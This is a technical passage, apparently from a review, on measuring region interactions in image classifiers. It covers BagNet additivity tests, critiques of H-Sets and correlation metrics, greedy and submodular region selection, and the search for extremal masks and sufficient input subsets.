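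The second measure was sparsity, the degree to which a map concentrates its scores on few pixels. H-Sets scored 0.94 to 0.98 out of 1 on ImageNet, usually the highest, although MoXI was slightly ahead on MobileNetV3. The sparsity of H-Sets depends largely on its limit on group size. Raising the limit from 250 to 5,000 pixels lowered sparsity from 0.99 to 0.85. A third measure was the correlation between scores and changes in the logit. Nearly every method was close to zero, and H-Sets was clearly ahead only for ResNet101 on ImageNet, with 0.25.

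It is unclear how much the Hessian contributed. When its threshold was raised from 0.1 to 0.8, the ROAD score on MobileNetV3 stayed between 0.37 and 0.41, which Mehrotra and colleagues interpret as robustness. Choosing the seeds at random lowered the score from 0.37 to 0.32 on MobileNetV3 and from 0.26 to 0.17 on ResNet101, so much of the method's performance may come from the first-order ranking that normally chooses them. A direct test would keep the seeds and group sizes but fill the groups with nearby pixels or with the pixels that have the largest gradients.

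### Whether the scores measure interaction

ROAD gives a good score to any ranking that puts influential pixels first, even in an additive network, so the group scores need a separate test. Mehrotra and colleagues correctly define the Harsanyi dividend with alternating signs and present their score as an estimate of it. But the score's formula and the printed algorithm both add the results for all sampled subsets, so the contributions of smaller groups are never subtracted.

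For example, suppose two pixels each add 1 to the logit whatever the other does, so the pair's dividend is 0. The slope is 1 for each pixel alone and 2/√2, or 1.41, for the pair, because the method scales every direction to length 1. Counting each subset once, the group scores 1 + 1 + 1.41 = 3.41. This also breaks the paper's condition that the scores should not add up to more than the total change in the logit, which is 2. Alternating the signs would not be enough to give the dividend of 0, since 1.41 − 1 − 1 = −0.59. The algorithm also sums over its samples without dividing by their number, so drawing 100 subsets instead of 50 roughly doubles the score.

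A slope is not the same as a dividend. For example, the pair of additive pixels has a slope of 1.41 and a dividend of 0. If each slope were a dividend, adding them all would give the group's total value, just as the dividends in the three-region example add up to 5.

Redundancy is a deeper problem for the method, which requires scores to be non-negative and superadditive, meaning that two separate groups combined must score at least the sum of their own scores. Two goldfish that each raise the confidence by 0.85 alone would need a joint score of at least 1.70, but together they raise it by only 0.85. Superadditive scores therefore cannot reproduce what redundant regions contribute. The sum over all subsets always meets the requirement because its terms are non-negative, so meeting it is not evidence that the network combines regions this way.

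The detection stage has the same bias. It keeps only positive Hessian entries, but the entries for redundant pixels tend to be negative (if both pixels differ from the fill in the same direction) or zero where the classifier's output is flat. H-Sets may still mark both goldfish, as two separate groups with positive scores. The map would then correctly show that both can matter, but not that one can replace the other.

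Measuring that takes little extra work. The five groups and the rest of the image make six regions, so 64 runs are enough to compute all their dividends exactly, including the negative ones. But the groups are made of scattered pixels, and hiding scattered pixels can itself disturb a network, so the 64 runs should be repeated with a different fill for the hidden pixels.

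## Testing how close a whole network is to additive

A full set of dividends describes only one picture, and even for a 7 × 7 grid it takes too much computation. To characterise a whole network with less computation, one can hide several separated regions at once and check whether the logit changes by the sum of the effects of hiding each one alone. Brendel and Bethge introduced such a test in 2019, together with a network that passes it by design.

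### BagNet, a network with additive logits

BagNet is a variant of ResNet-50 that replaces many of the 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters. A 1 × 1 filter covers a single position, so it does not enlarge the receptive field. Each unit in the last convolutional layer therefore depends only on a small patch of the image, which is 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide in the three versions. BagNet computes 2,048 features for each patch, converts them into one local logit per class, and averages the local logits over all patches.

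BagNet is named after older "bag-of-features" classifiers, which counted local features and ignored their positions. Brendel and Bethge point out that five loose wheels would give such a network more evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a bicycle. BagNet relies on fingers against a greenish background to identify the tench, a large fish, because people tend to hold the fish up for the camera.

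BagNet is still fairly accurate. With 33-pixel patches, the correct ImageNet class is among its five highest-scoring classes for 87.6% of images. With 17-pixel patches the figure is 80.5%, about the same as for AlexNet. It is slower than ResNet-50, at about 155 images per second compared with 570. (Small receptive fields also limit how many local logits an adversarial patch can reach, so they can serve as a defence.)

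The proof that its logits are additive is short. Suppose the patches are q pixels wide, and someone changes the picture in several places so far apart that no patch touches two of them. Then:

1. If a patch touches none of the changes, its local logit stays the same.
2. If a patch touches one change, its local logit shifts by the same amount whether or not the other changes are present.
3. For every patch, the joint shift is therefore the sum of the separate shifts, at most one of which is not zero.
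4. The network's logit is the average of the local logits, so its joint shift is also the sum of the separate shifts.

A horizontal or vertical gap of q − 1 unchanged pixels is enough, because a patch would have to be q + 1 pixels across to touch both sides. The proof applies to logits, not class confidences, and does not cover regions that are closer together than this.

By the same reasoning, a larger group of regions has a dividend of zero unless a single patch touches all of them. On a 7 × 7 grid of 32-pixel cells, a 33-pixel patch can touch at most a 2 × 2 block of cells. Only 385 groups can therefore have a non-zero dividend, and computing them all takes 386 runs, compared with 563 trillion for an ordinary network. This makes BagNet useful for checking measurement code. If the code gives a non-zero interaction between two cells with another cell between them, either the code is wrong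 or the fill for one region depends on the other.

Averaging local scores is not enough to make a network additive. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) reads local logits out of ordinary classifiers that, like BagNet, average their last grid. But in an ordinary ResNet, each local logit can depend on most of the picture, so hiding either of two regions may change many of the same logits.

### Masking squares separately and together

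To compare ordinary networks with BagNet, Brendel and Bethge used the following test:

1. Divide the image into squares and select every second square in every second row. The selected squares cover about a quarter of the image.
2. Replace one selected square with its own mean colour, record the change in the logit, and restore the square. Repeat this for each selected square and add up the changes.
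3. Replace all the selected squares at once and record the joint change.
4. Calculate the correlation between the sums and the joint changes.

With 28-pixel squares on a 224 × 224 image, there are 16 selected squares, so the test takes 18 runs per image. The selected squares never share a side, which avoids the false interactions that shared borders can create.

Brendel and Bethge repeated the test with squares of different sizes and plotted the correlations. VGG-16 showed few interactions between parts more than 30 pixels apart. Its design doesn't guarantee this, because its last layers combine activations from the whole picture. Deeper and more accurate networks showed more interactions.

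The squares and the gaps between them grow together, so the 30-pixel figure does not isolate the effect of distance. As the squares grow from 28 to 56 pixels, their number also falls from 16 to 4, and the number of pairs that could interact falls from 120 to 6. Having fewer pairs could partly explain a correlation that rises with square size. Varying the gap while keeping the size and number of squares fixed would separate these effects.

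The fill may also affect deep networks differently than it affects VGG-16. Masking a quarter of the picture can push a network towards unrelated classes, as Jain and colleagues found with black patches. If this happens only when all the squares are masked, it looks like an interaction between the squares.

### What correlation leaves out

Correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, whatever its slope or starting height. Suppose that in four images, the separate changes add up to 2, 4, 6 and 8 respectively. The table shows four possible sets of joint changes. The error is the average distance between the joint change and the sum, as a percentage of the average joint change.

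| Network | Joint changes | Correlation | Slope | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Always half the sum | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 100% |
| Always 3 more than the sum | 5, 7, 9, 11 | 1 | 1 | 38% |
| Scattered | 4, 2, 8, 6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 40% |

The second row is the "both needed" case, where the two separate losses add up to twice the joint loss. A network that worked this way on every image would have a perfect correlation despite its strong interactions. The scattered network has a much lower correlation but is closer to additive.

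Correlation also depends on how much the images differ from one another, so a varied set of photographs can make a network look more additive. Suppose the joint change equals the sum plus an unrelated error with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation is about 0.71 if the sums also have a standard deviation of 1, and about 0.98 if they have a standard deviation of 5, although the errors are just as large.

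A fuller report would include the slope, intercept and error along with the correlation. A slope below 1 suggests that the squares are mostly complementary, and a slope above 1 that they are mostly redundant. The intercept is needed for cases like the third row, where the slope is 1 but every joint change is too large. Plotting individual images would show whether a few images determine the result. Brendel and Bethge's curves are good evidence that the sum predicts the joint change better for VGG-16 than for deeper networks, but they don't establish on their own that the two are equal.

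### What a regular grid can miss

Opposite interactions can cancel, as in the dog example, so a picture may contain interactions even when the sum matches the joint change exactly. For example, a picture with one redundant pair at −2 and one complementary pair at +2 would pass the test.

The test also covers few of the possible pairs. On an 8 × 8 grid, it masks only 16 of the 64 cells, which gives 120 of the 2,016 pairs. If both of a dog's eyes lie in cells that it never masks, it can't measure any interaction between them. Shifting the pattern by one cell across, down and diagonally covers every cell, but still only 480 pairs. None of these pairs are neighbouring cells, which Deng and colleagues expected to interact most strongly. The test also covers only contexts in which at least three quarters of the picture is visible.

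Random sets of squares with a fixed size and a minimum gap would avoid the dependence on one pattern. To keep interactions of opposite sign from cancelling, a researcher can measure each pair of squares separately and plot the average absolute interaction against distance. Measuring every pair on the 8 × 8 grid in the full picture takes 2,081 runs per image, which is practical for a few hundred images. A BagNet measured the same way would provide a baseline, since its interactions should fall to zero at a known distance.

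### Scrambled textures and small masked patches

Brendel and Bethge gave two further reasons to think ordinary networks resemble BagNet. One was that VGG-16 could still classify images whose parts had been scrambled. They made these images with a texture synthesis method that records which features occur together in each layer, but not where, and then generates a new picture with the same statistics. VGG-16's accuracy was 90.1% on the original images and 79.4% on the scrambled ones, many of which are hard for people to recognise.

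This is evidence that VGG-16 depends little on the overall arrangement of an object, which is a different property from additivity. If one wheel anywhere in the picture raises a network's output and a second wheel adds nothing, the output doesn't depend on arrangement, but it isn't additive either. A network can also be additive and still depend on position, for example by adding a fixed amount to its output for blue at the top of the picture. The method also matches statistics of the hidden activations in a network of this kind, which may make the generated images unusually easy for VGG-16 to classify.

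The same synthesis fails for ResNets and DenseNets. Brendel and Bethge suggested that stronger interactions might be the reason. *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer* (2021) suggests instead that the shortcut connections in ResNets let a few very large activations dominate the statistics. The failure is therefore weak evidence of interactions between regions.

The other reason was that BagNet and ordinary networks depend on similar parts of the image. Brendel and Bethge masked the 100 patches of 8 × 8 pixels that a heatmap ranked highest, about 13% of the image, and measured the average probability of the leading class. The table compares BagNet-17's heatmaps with those of DeepLIFT, which had access to the tested network.

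| Network tested | Patches chosen by DeepLIFT | Patches chosen by BagNet-17 |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.162 | 0.151 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.379 | 0.263 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.479 | 0.371 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.423 | 0.326 |

Patches selected using BagNet-17's heatmaps were more damaging for all four networks, although the heatmaps used no information about those networks. This is good evidence that the networks share important regions, but they may combine those regions in different ways.

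Brendel and Bethge take the deeper networks' higher probabilities as a sign that these networks use larger spatial relationships. The probabilities could also be higher because the evidence is redundant and the remaining parts are enough to identify the class, because the deeper networks were more confident before masking, or because the fill disrupts them less. Recording logits before and after masking would help separate these explanations.

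### Showing every patch alone

In a related test in 2022, Balasubramanian and Feizi showed a network each patch of an image alone and added up the features it computed. They then compared this total with the features of the complete image using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional.

| Patch width | ResNet-50, grey | ResNet-50, layer masking | ViT-B/16, grey |
|---|---|---|---|
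| 112 pixels | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| 56 pixels | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| 32 pixels | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| 16 pixels | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.09 |

Balasubramanian and Feizi attribute the lower values of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, to attention, which combines distant patches from the first layer onward. But the comparison favours ResNet-50 because its features are never negative. Two unrelated lists of non-negative numbers can easily have a cosine similarity of about 0.5, while the similarity between unrelated lists containing both signs averages about zero.

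The sum also includes the network's response to the fill 196 times, once for each 16-pixel patch, so even an additive network could score below 1. Subtracting the features of a blank image from every term would fix this for grey fill. Cosine similarity also ignores scale, so a total twice as large as the real features would still score 1. The gap between grey and layer masking still shows how much one network's measured additivity depends on how researchers hide the regions.

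### How far apart can useful relationships be?

Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, tested whether networks can learn relationships between separate local features. They trained small ResNets with receptive fields from 11 to 227 pixels wide, froze them, and added a second network that combined their features across the image. The second network raised accuracy a lot for sketches when the receptive fields were small, and less for ImageNet and animal photographs. When it received the features in a fixed scrambled order, the gain disappeared for the photographs and shrank for the sketches.

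Convolutional networks can therefore learn to use arrangement when local features are not enough. Even for sketches, though, widening the original receptive field beyond 47 pixels, or about 4% of the image area, helped little.

The effect also varied between ImageNet classes. Farahat and colleagues scrambled the local features at test time and divided each class's score after scrambling by its score before. With 11-pixel features, the ratio ranged from 0.05 to 0.91. Zebras and brain coral, which have distinctive textures, were among the least affected classes, while water towers and horse carts were among the most affected. A single additivity figure for an ImageNet classifier would average over these differences, so results for each class are worth reporting.

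### Newer networks and newer training

Some later designs enlarge the area of the image that a network can use. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022) built a convolutional network whose largest filters span 31 × 31 positions of a layer's internal grid instead of the usual 3 × 3, and found that it relied more on shape than networks with small filters did. But modern networks can still rely mainly on a small area. *Convolutional Networks with Oriented 1D Kernels* (2023) measured how much each pixel contributes to the central unit of the last layer, and found that in ConvNeXt, a convolutional design from 2022, pixels near the centre contributed most.

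Training matters at least as much. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) cut 800 photographs into 3 × 3 or 6 × 6 pieces and shuffled them. The table shows what share of its original accuracy each network kept.

| Network | 3 × 3 pieces | 6 × 6 pieces |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% |
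| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 93% | 42% |
| ConvMixer | 92% | 44% |
| ConvNeXt | 94% | 61% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93% | 64% |
| People | 97% | 76% |

Changing only how ResNet-50 was trained had about as much effect as replacing it with ConvNeXt. This may be partly because the network had already seen images similar to shuffled ones during training, since Burgert and colleagues note that some training methods alter images in ways that resemble shuffling.

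A large drop can occur even if a network uses no long-range relationships. Shuffling the pieces of a 6 × 6 grid would disturb nearly all of BagNet-33's evidence, because only about 3% of the 33-pixel patches in a picture lie entirely inside one piece. With a 3 × 3 grid, about 44% of these patches stay intact. The basic ResNet-50's results are therefore compatible with a strong dependence on local shape, which is how Burgert and colleagues interpret them.

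Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, tested the effect of arrangement more directly. They generated 72 pairs of pictures in which the same 16 square pieces form two different animals, such as a wolf and an elephant. A network gets credit for a pair only if it recognises both animals. If its logits were sums of a fixed score for each piece, regardless of the piece's position, it would assign both pictures the same class and fail every pair.

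The three BagNets each recognised between one and four of the 72 pairs, and ResNet-50 recognised 12, or 17%. A vision transformer trained on labelled images reached 24%, while one of the same size and similar ImageNet accuracy, trained to match images with text, reached 78%. This again suggests that training matters more than the choice between convolution and attention. The low scores may partly reflect the style of the pictures, because they are generated paintings and a network may fail to recognise one in any arrangement.

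Convolutional networks also do not always differ from other architectures. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) found no significant difference between convolutional networks and transformers trained on ImageNet, either in overall performance or in how much they benefited from joining contour elements.

In some tasks, an additive network loses little accuracy. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) averages logits from separate 64-pixel patches of chest X-rays, so its logits are exactly additive across patches. It performed about as well as EfficientNetV2-S, which processes the whole image, except on pneumonia. Local evidence is therefore enough for most of the conditions tested, but EfficientNetV2-S may still combine that evidence non-additively.

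Nobody appears to have published results of the 2019 masking test on ConvNeXt or other recent convolutional networks. Yan and colleagues tested additivity in 2026, but they switched off branches inside ResNets instead of hiding image regions. The claim that well-separated regions hardly interact is therefore supported for VGG-16 but should not be extended to newer designs. Brendel and Bethge's broader point, that local features can support high accuracy, has held up better. A useful test would compare ResNet-50 under basic and modern training with ConvNeXt, using BagNet-33 as a control. At 18 runs per image, 1,000 photographs would take only 18,000 runs for each network.

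## Greedy search for one influential set of regions

Additivity tests describe how a network behaves across many pictures. For a single picture, people usually want to know which regions the decision depends on. This can mean either the smallest set of regions that keeps the decision the same when everything else is hidden, or the smallest set whose removal changes it.

If the output is additive over regions, one ranking shows both which regions to keep to preserve the decision and which to hide to destroy it. When regions interact, these two sets can differ. If an image contains two redundant goldfish, keeping either one preserves the decision, but destroying it requires hiding both. If the network needs both halves of an object, hiding either half destroys the decision, but preserving it requires keeping both.

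"Smallest" is also a stronger condition than "minimal". In *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kroening and Sun (2021) define an explanation as a minimal set of pixels that is enough for the classification when the rest have the background colour. They note that an image can have several such sets, which may differ in size, and that finding one exactly is intractable. Most methods therefore use greedy search, which builds a set one region at a time and never revises a choice.

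### Adding regions or removing them

Forward selection starts from a blank picture:

1. Show each hidden region in turn, together with the regions already chosen, and record the output.
2. Keep the region that gives the highest output.
3. Repeat until the output reaches a threshold, such as a confidence of 0.90, or the set reaches a chosen size.

Backward elimination starts from the complete picture:

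1. Hide each visible region in turn, along with the regions already removed, and record the output.
2. Remove the region whose loss leaves the output highest.
3. Repeat until removing any further region would take the output below the threshold.

On a 7 × 7 grid, choosing ten regions by forward selection takes 49 + 48 + … + 40 = 445 runs of the network, whereas testing every possible set of ten would take about 8.2 billion. Backward elimination takes 1,170 runs to get down to ten regions, and ranking all 49 takes 1,225 runs in either direction. A greedy search for the most damaging set starts from the complete picture and, at each step, hides the region that lowers the output most. Hiding ten regions this way also takes 445 runs.

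Forward selection takes less computation for small sets, but it makes its first choices on images that are almost entirely fill, so any distortion from the fill can affect the whole search. Backward elimination reaches such images only near the end.

### How each search fails

Suppose a network gives these confidences, and the threshold is 0.90:

| Visible regions | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
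|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.96 |

Forward selection takes C first because it has the highest confidence alone. Adding A or B then gives a confidence of only 0.32, so the search selects all three regions to pass the threshold, although A and B alone would have been enough. It misses this pair because A and B are complementary, and each adds little confidence unless the other is visible.

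Pruning the finished set corrects this mistake. Hiding C leaves a score of 0.95, so C can be removed. Pruning takes little compute and is always worth doing, but it would not help if the search were limited to two regions and had already stopped at 0.32.

Backward elimination succeeds on this picture, because it removes C first. It fails on another one:

| Visible regions | A | B | D | A, B | A, D | B, D | A, B, D |
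|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

Hiding D leaves a score of 0.96, while hiding A or B leaves 0.93, so the search removes D first. Removing A or B next would leave 0.10, so the search stops with both, even though D alone gives 0.92. Pruning cannot help, because A and B form a minimal sufficient set, though not the smallest one. The search fails because D is redundant with the pair, so D looks dispensable while A and B are visible.

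Forward selection would have found D in its first round. It is therefore sensible to run both searches and keep the smaller result, although both can go wrong on the same picture. Two full rankings take up to 2,450 runs. It also helps to continue each search past the threshold, because hiding a region sometimes raises the output. The confidence may therefore fall below 0.90 and later recover with fewer regions visible.

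### When greedy selection has a guarantee

A score F is submodular if adding a region to a set never raises F by more after other regions have joined the set. F is monotone if adding a region never lowers it, and normalised if F(none) = 0. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that forward selection on a score with all three properties reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best value possible with the same number of regions.

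To prove the guarantee, suppose the best set has k regions. Adding all of them to the current set would raise the score at least to the best value. Because the score is submodular, their joint gain is no more than the sum of their separate gains, so at least one of them closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap. Greedy search adds the region with the largest gain, so after k steps the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of its original size, a fraction that is always below 1/e. For ten regions, this is 0.9^10, or about 0.35, so the guarantee is about 65%.

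Submodularity is a condition on interactions. For any context S and regions i and j, it requires

F(S with i) − F(S) ≥ F(S with i and j) − F(S with j)

Moving everything to one side gives

F(S with i and j) − F(S with i) − F(S with j) + F(S) ≤ 0

The left side is the interaction of i and j in context S, so a submodular score has no positive interaction between any pair in any context. The converse also holds, because if no pair ever interacts positively, adding one region to the set never increases the gain from adding another. The guarantee therefore no longer applies if even one pair of regions interacts positively in one context.

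The first example shows how far forward selection can fall short of the best pair. Suppose the blank picture has a confidence of 0.05, which we subtract from every value to normalise the score. The best pair, A and B, then scores 0.90, and the pair that forward selection finds scores 0.27, or 30% of the best. If C raised the confidence only to 0.06, whatever else it was paired with, the search would still take C first and end with about 1% of the best score.

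Even when the guarantee holds, it may be too weak for a search with a threshold. If the best set of a given size has a confidence of 0.95, the guarantee ensures only that greedy search finds a set of that size with a confidence of at least about 0.62.

The condition is reversed for the search that hides the most damaging regions, because its score is the loss from hiding a set, and interactions in the loss have the opposite sign. The guarantee therefore holds if and only if no pair of regions is redundant. In the goldfish picture, hiding either fish alone changes nothing, so the search first hides a piece of pondweed that lowers the confidence by 0.02. Both searches have the guarantee only if the output is additive, and then ranking single regions would be enough.

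### Greedy search on real networks

In 2014, Bolei Zhou and colleagues applied backward elimination to convolutional networks for scene recognition. They divided each image into segments and repeatedly removed the segment whose absence lowered the score least, until the network misclassified the image. This stopping rule requires only that the predicted class stay the same, which is weaker than requiring confidence to stay above 0.90.

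Chockler and colleagues also preserve the class, but they rank the regions before building the set. They rank each region by its "responsibility", which is 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of other regions that must be hidden before hiding this one changes the class. When both halves of an object are needed for the class, each half has a responsibility of 1, and each of two redundant goldfish has 1/2, so redundant regions no longer look irrelevant. The method divides the picture into four parts, calculates their responsibilities, subdivides the parts that matter, and averages the results over several different divisions. It then adds pixels in order of responsibility until the original class returns.

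If "keeps the class" means a confidence of at least 0.90, this ranking solves the first example, because A and B have a responsibility of 1 and C has 0. In the second example, all three regions have a responsibility of 1/2, so whether the method finds D depends on how it breaks the tie.

MoXI uses forward selection to find the patches that restore a decision and a separate greedy search for those whose removal destroys it. Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera, in *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions*, show how interactions enter each step. With S already chosen, picking the region b with the highest v(S with b) is the same as maximising this sum:

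[v(b) − v(none)] + [v(S with b) − v(S) − v(b) + v(none)]

The first bracket is the gain from showing b on a blank picture. The second is b's interaction with the chosen set, treated as a single region. The search can therefore select a region with a smaller gain of its own over one with a larger gain that mostly repeats what is already visible. MoXI takes little compute, but it measures the interaction in only one context, so it does not calculate the Shapley interaction index, which averages over contexts.

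The main experiment used ViT-T, a small vision transformer, on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, each divided into a 14 × 14 grid of patches. When only the 4% of patches chosen by MoXI (about eight) were visible, the model classified 90% of the photographs correctly. Accuracy was 25% with the patches that had the highest Shapley values and 2% with those chosen by Grad-CAM, a gradient-based heatmap. In the removal test, hiding 10% of the patches lowered accuracy to 16% when MoXI chose them and to about 79% when Grad-CAM did. Sumiyasu and colleagues report similar results for DeiT-T, another transformer, and for the convolutional network ResNet-18.

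These gaps overstate the advantage of accounting for interactions, because MoXI chooses patches using the same output that the test measures. It also used different orders for showing and hiding patches, while each heatmap method used one order for both. MoXI's two searches selected visibly different patches. In a photograph of a duck, the patches that restored the class when shown included some of the sea, while those that removed the class when hidden were all on the duck.

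In a controlled test, each picture combined four handwritten digits, and the network had to output the sum of the distinct digits, so 2, 2 and 1 make 3. MoXI did better than Shapley values when two or three digits were visible, because it avoided choosing repeated digits. However, the sum of distinct digits is submodular, so this task tests redundancy, which greedy selection handles well, and gives little evidence about complementary regions.

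*Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (Czarnecki, Korniak and colleagues, 2026) describes another problem with choosing the regions with the highest Shapley values. In its example, three players together produce two units and another two players together produce one. The Shapley values are 0.67 for each of the three and 0.5 for each of the two, so choosing the top three excludes the smaller group. The paper's method lowers the values of players who share a contribution with a player already chosen, and it picks two from the larger group and one from the smaller. This selection is a fairer summary of the picture, but it is not a sufficient set. Its output is 0 because each group produces nothing when a member is missing, whereas the top three have an output of 2.

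### Submodular region selection and its successors

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Less is More*, tried to secure the 63% guarantee by designing a submodular score for image regions. It adds four parts with equal weight:

- Confidence is high when the network's uncertainty about the visible regions is low.
- Effectiveness adds up the distance from each chosen region to its nearest neighbour in the set, measured between the network's features for them, to discourage repeats.
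- Consistency is the similarity between the features of the chosen regions, shown alone, and the target features.
- Collaboration is 1 minus the same similarity for the picture with the chosen regions hidden.

The claim that this score is submodular and monotone depends on the assumption that every added region contributes to the interpretation. But adding a region can lower effectiveness. For example, if two regions have features at a distance of 1, their effectiveness is 2. Adding a third region at a distance of 0.1 from one and 1 from the other lowers effectiveness to 0.1 + 1 + 0.1 = 1.2.

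Consistency and collaboration conflict with submodularity more directly. Consistency measures the interaction of a pair of regions in the context S, and collaboration measures it, with the opposite sign, in the context of all regions outside S and the pair. When the two parts are added, the pair's interaction is its value in the first context minus its value in the second. Swapping the contexts reverses the sign, so a pair that interacts negatively in one context interacts positively in the other. The sum is therefore submodular only if it is additive. For the whole objective to be submodular, the other two parts would have to cancel every positive interaction.

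The combination is still a good guide for the search. It adds the confidence with only the chosen regions visible to the loss in confidence from hiding them. In the first example, A scores 0.05 + (0.96 − 0.32) = 0.69 and C scores 0.30 + (0.96 − 0.95) = 0.31, so the search takes A, then B. In the second example, it takes D immediately. The search can still fail if the image contains two dogs and the network needs both halves of at least one face. Showing half of one face then doesn't raise the confidence, and hiding that half doesn't lower it because the other dog's face is intact.

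The 2024 tests used convolutional networks on two face datasets and one bird dataset. The method grouped patches of similar rank in an existing heatmap into regions, then reordered the regions. With heatmaps from HSIC-Attribution, the method raised the area under the insertion curve from 0.684 to 0.726 for birds and from 0.569 to 0.575 for the Celeb-A faces.

The effect was larger on 400 misclassified bird photographs. The highest confidence the search found in the correct class averaged 0.45, compared with 0.25 for the original heatmap and 0.52 for a plain 10 × 10 grid. Revealing more regions of these photographs therefore often lowers confidence in the correct class, which is hard to reconcile with a monotone score.

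Finer grids gave worse results for correctly classified birds. The insertion area fell from 0.690 with 49 cells to 0.616 with 100 and 0.581 with 196. This is consistent with smaller cells depending more on their neighbours, which would lead greedy selection to overlook them. But finer cells also create more border with the fill, and the face results showed no steady decline.

In a second paper titled *Less is More*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025) present a successor called LiMA and no longer assume that the score is submodular or monotone. They explicitly allow for complementary and harmful regions, and judge the search only by its results. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) also retreats from the guarantee. It acknowledges that interactions may prevent a network's score from being exactly submodular, but maintains that greedy search remains effective for ranking regions.

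LiMA also saves time by filling the ranking from both ends. In each round it adds the best remaining region to the front. It then takes the eight lowest-scoring regions from that round, tests them together with those already at the back, and moves one of them there. For 49 regions this takes 805 evaluations of the score instead of 1,225. However, LiMA may permanently move a region to the back because it scores low early, even though it matters in combination with another region. The collaboration part reduces this risk somewhat, because hiding such a region from the complete picture lowers the output.

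The tests covered eight foundation models (large general-purpose networks such as CLIP and ImageBind), along with vision transformers and other designs. Chen and colleagues counted the steps at which adding one region changed the response by more than 0.5. These jumps were more common in models with more pretraining or more parameters. For ImageBind, sharp drops were more common in misclassified images than in correctly classified ones. They point out that a jump does not prove that regions interact, because one region may have a strong effect of its own.

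### Masks optimised by gradient

A search does not have to choose regions one at a time. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, published in 2019, adjust a mask over the whole picture at once. Each point of the mask has a value between 0, where the picture is fully blurred, and 1, where it is untouched. The method works as follows:

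1. Fix the area to preserve, for example 10% of the picture, and start with everything visible.
2. Calculate how the class's logit changes with every mask value, and adjust them all slightly to raise it.
3. Sort the mask values and penalise any difference from a list in which 90% are 0 and 10% are 1. This enforces the area and pushes the values towards 0 or 1.
4. Build the mask from smooth overlapping discs, so it cannot break up into single pixels.
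5. Repeat for 1,600 steps, then start again with another area. The smallest area that keeps the logit at its original level is the answer.

With the six areas used in the study, this takes 9,600 steps per picture, each with a forward and a backward pass through the network. Greedy selection of ten regions on a 7 × 7 grid takes 445 forward passes. But the mask follows an object's outline much more closely, and two complementary parts can gain weight together.

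The same method can search for the area whose removal lowers the logit most. In a photograph of a porcupine, preserving about 15% of the image gave a higher logit than the whole image did, and blurring about 20% lowered the logit roughly as much as blurring all of it.

Fong and colleagues call the result extremal, meaning that no smaller mask does as well. This holds only among smooth masks, and only if the optimisation has found the best one. Gradient steps can stop at a mask that no small change improves, even though a very different mask would be better. The method also tries only the areas on a fixed list, so if 5% and 10% are adjacent entries, a result of 10% shows only that 5% was too little.

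The tests measured whether the mask's strongest point fell on the object, using two convolutional networks, VGG16 and ResNet50. On the VOC07 photographs, the masks scored 88.7% for VGG16, compared with Grad-CAM's 86.6%, and 86.3% for ResNet50, compared with Grad-CAM's 90.4%. In the examples shown, the masks usually covered the object or a distinctive part of it, such as an elephant's tusk. Similar searches without the smoothness condition had found patterns that exploit oddities of the network.

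### Sufficient input subsets

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) searched over single pixels with no such condition. Their method finds a "sufficient input subset", a small set of pixels that keeps the class confidence above a threshold when the mean colour replaces all the others. It uses backward elimination, at each step removing the pixel whose removal lowers the confidence least.

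Ranking all 1,024 pixels of a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image takes 524,800 runs. A 224 × 224 image would take about 1.26 billion. For ImageNet, Carter and colleagues therefore used the gradient to rank all remaining pixels in one pass and removed many at a time. The final set still has to pass the threshold, but it may be larger than necessary. Ranking by gradient treats the pixels' effects as additive, so the method can remove a group of redundant pixels together even though the network needs at least one of them.

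All the networks were convolutional. ResNet20, ResNet18 and VGG16, trained on CIFAR-10, needed on average less than 5% of the pixels to reach a confidence of 0.99. Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, needed 9.14% to reach a confidence of 0.90. The pixels looked like meaningless specks and were often outside the object. For a pizza, they were on the plate and the table, and for a traffic light, they were in the sky.

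Carter and colleagues use the term overinterpretation for cases where a network finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that people find meaningless. They kept the top-ranked 5% of pixels in every CIFAR-10 image, about 51 pixels, and measured accuracy in several ways.

| Training and test pictures | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on full pictures | 92.5% | 95.2% | 93.7% |
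| Trained on full pictures, tested on selected 5% | 92.5% | 94.8% | 93.3% |
| Trained and tested on selected 5% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 92.6% |
| Trained on full pictures, tested on random 5% | 10.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| Trained and tested on random 5% | 50.3% | 51.3% | 53.7% |

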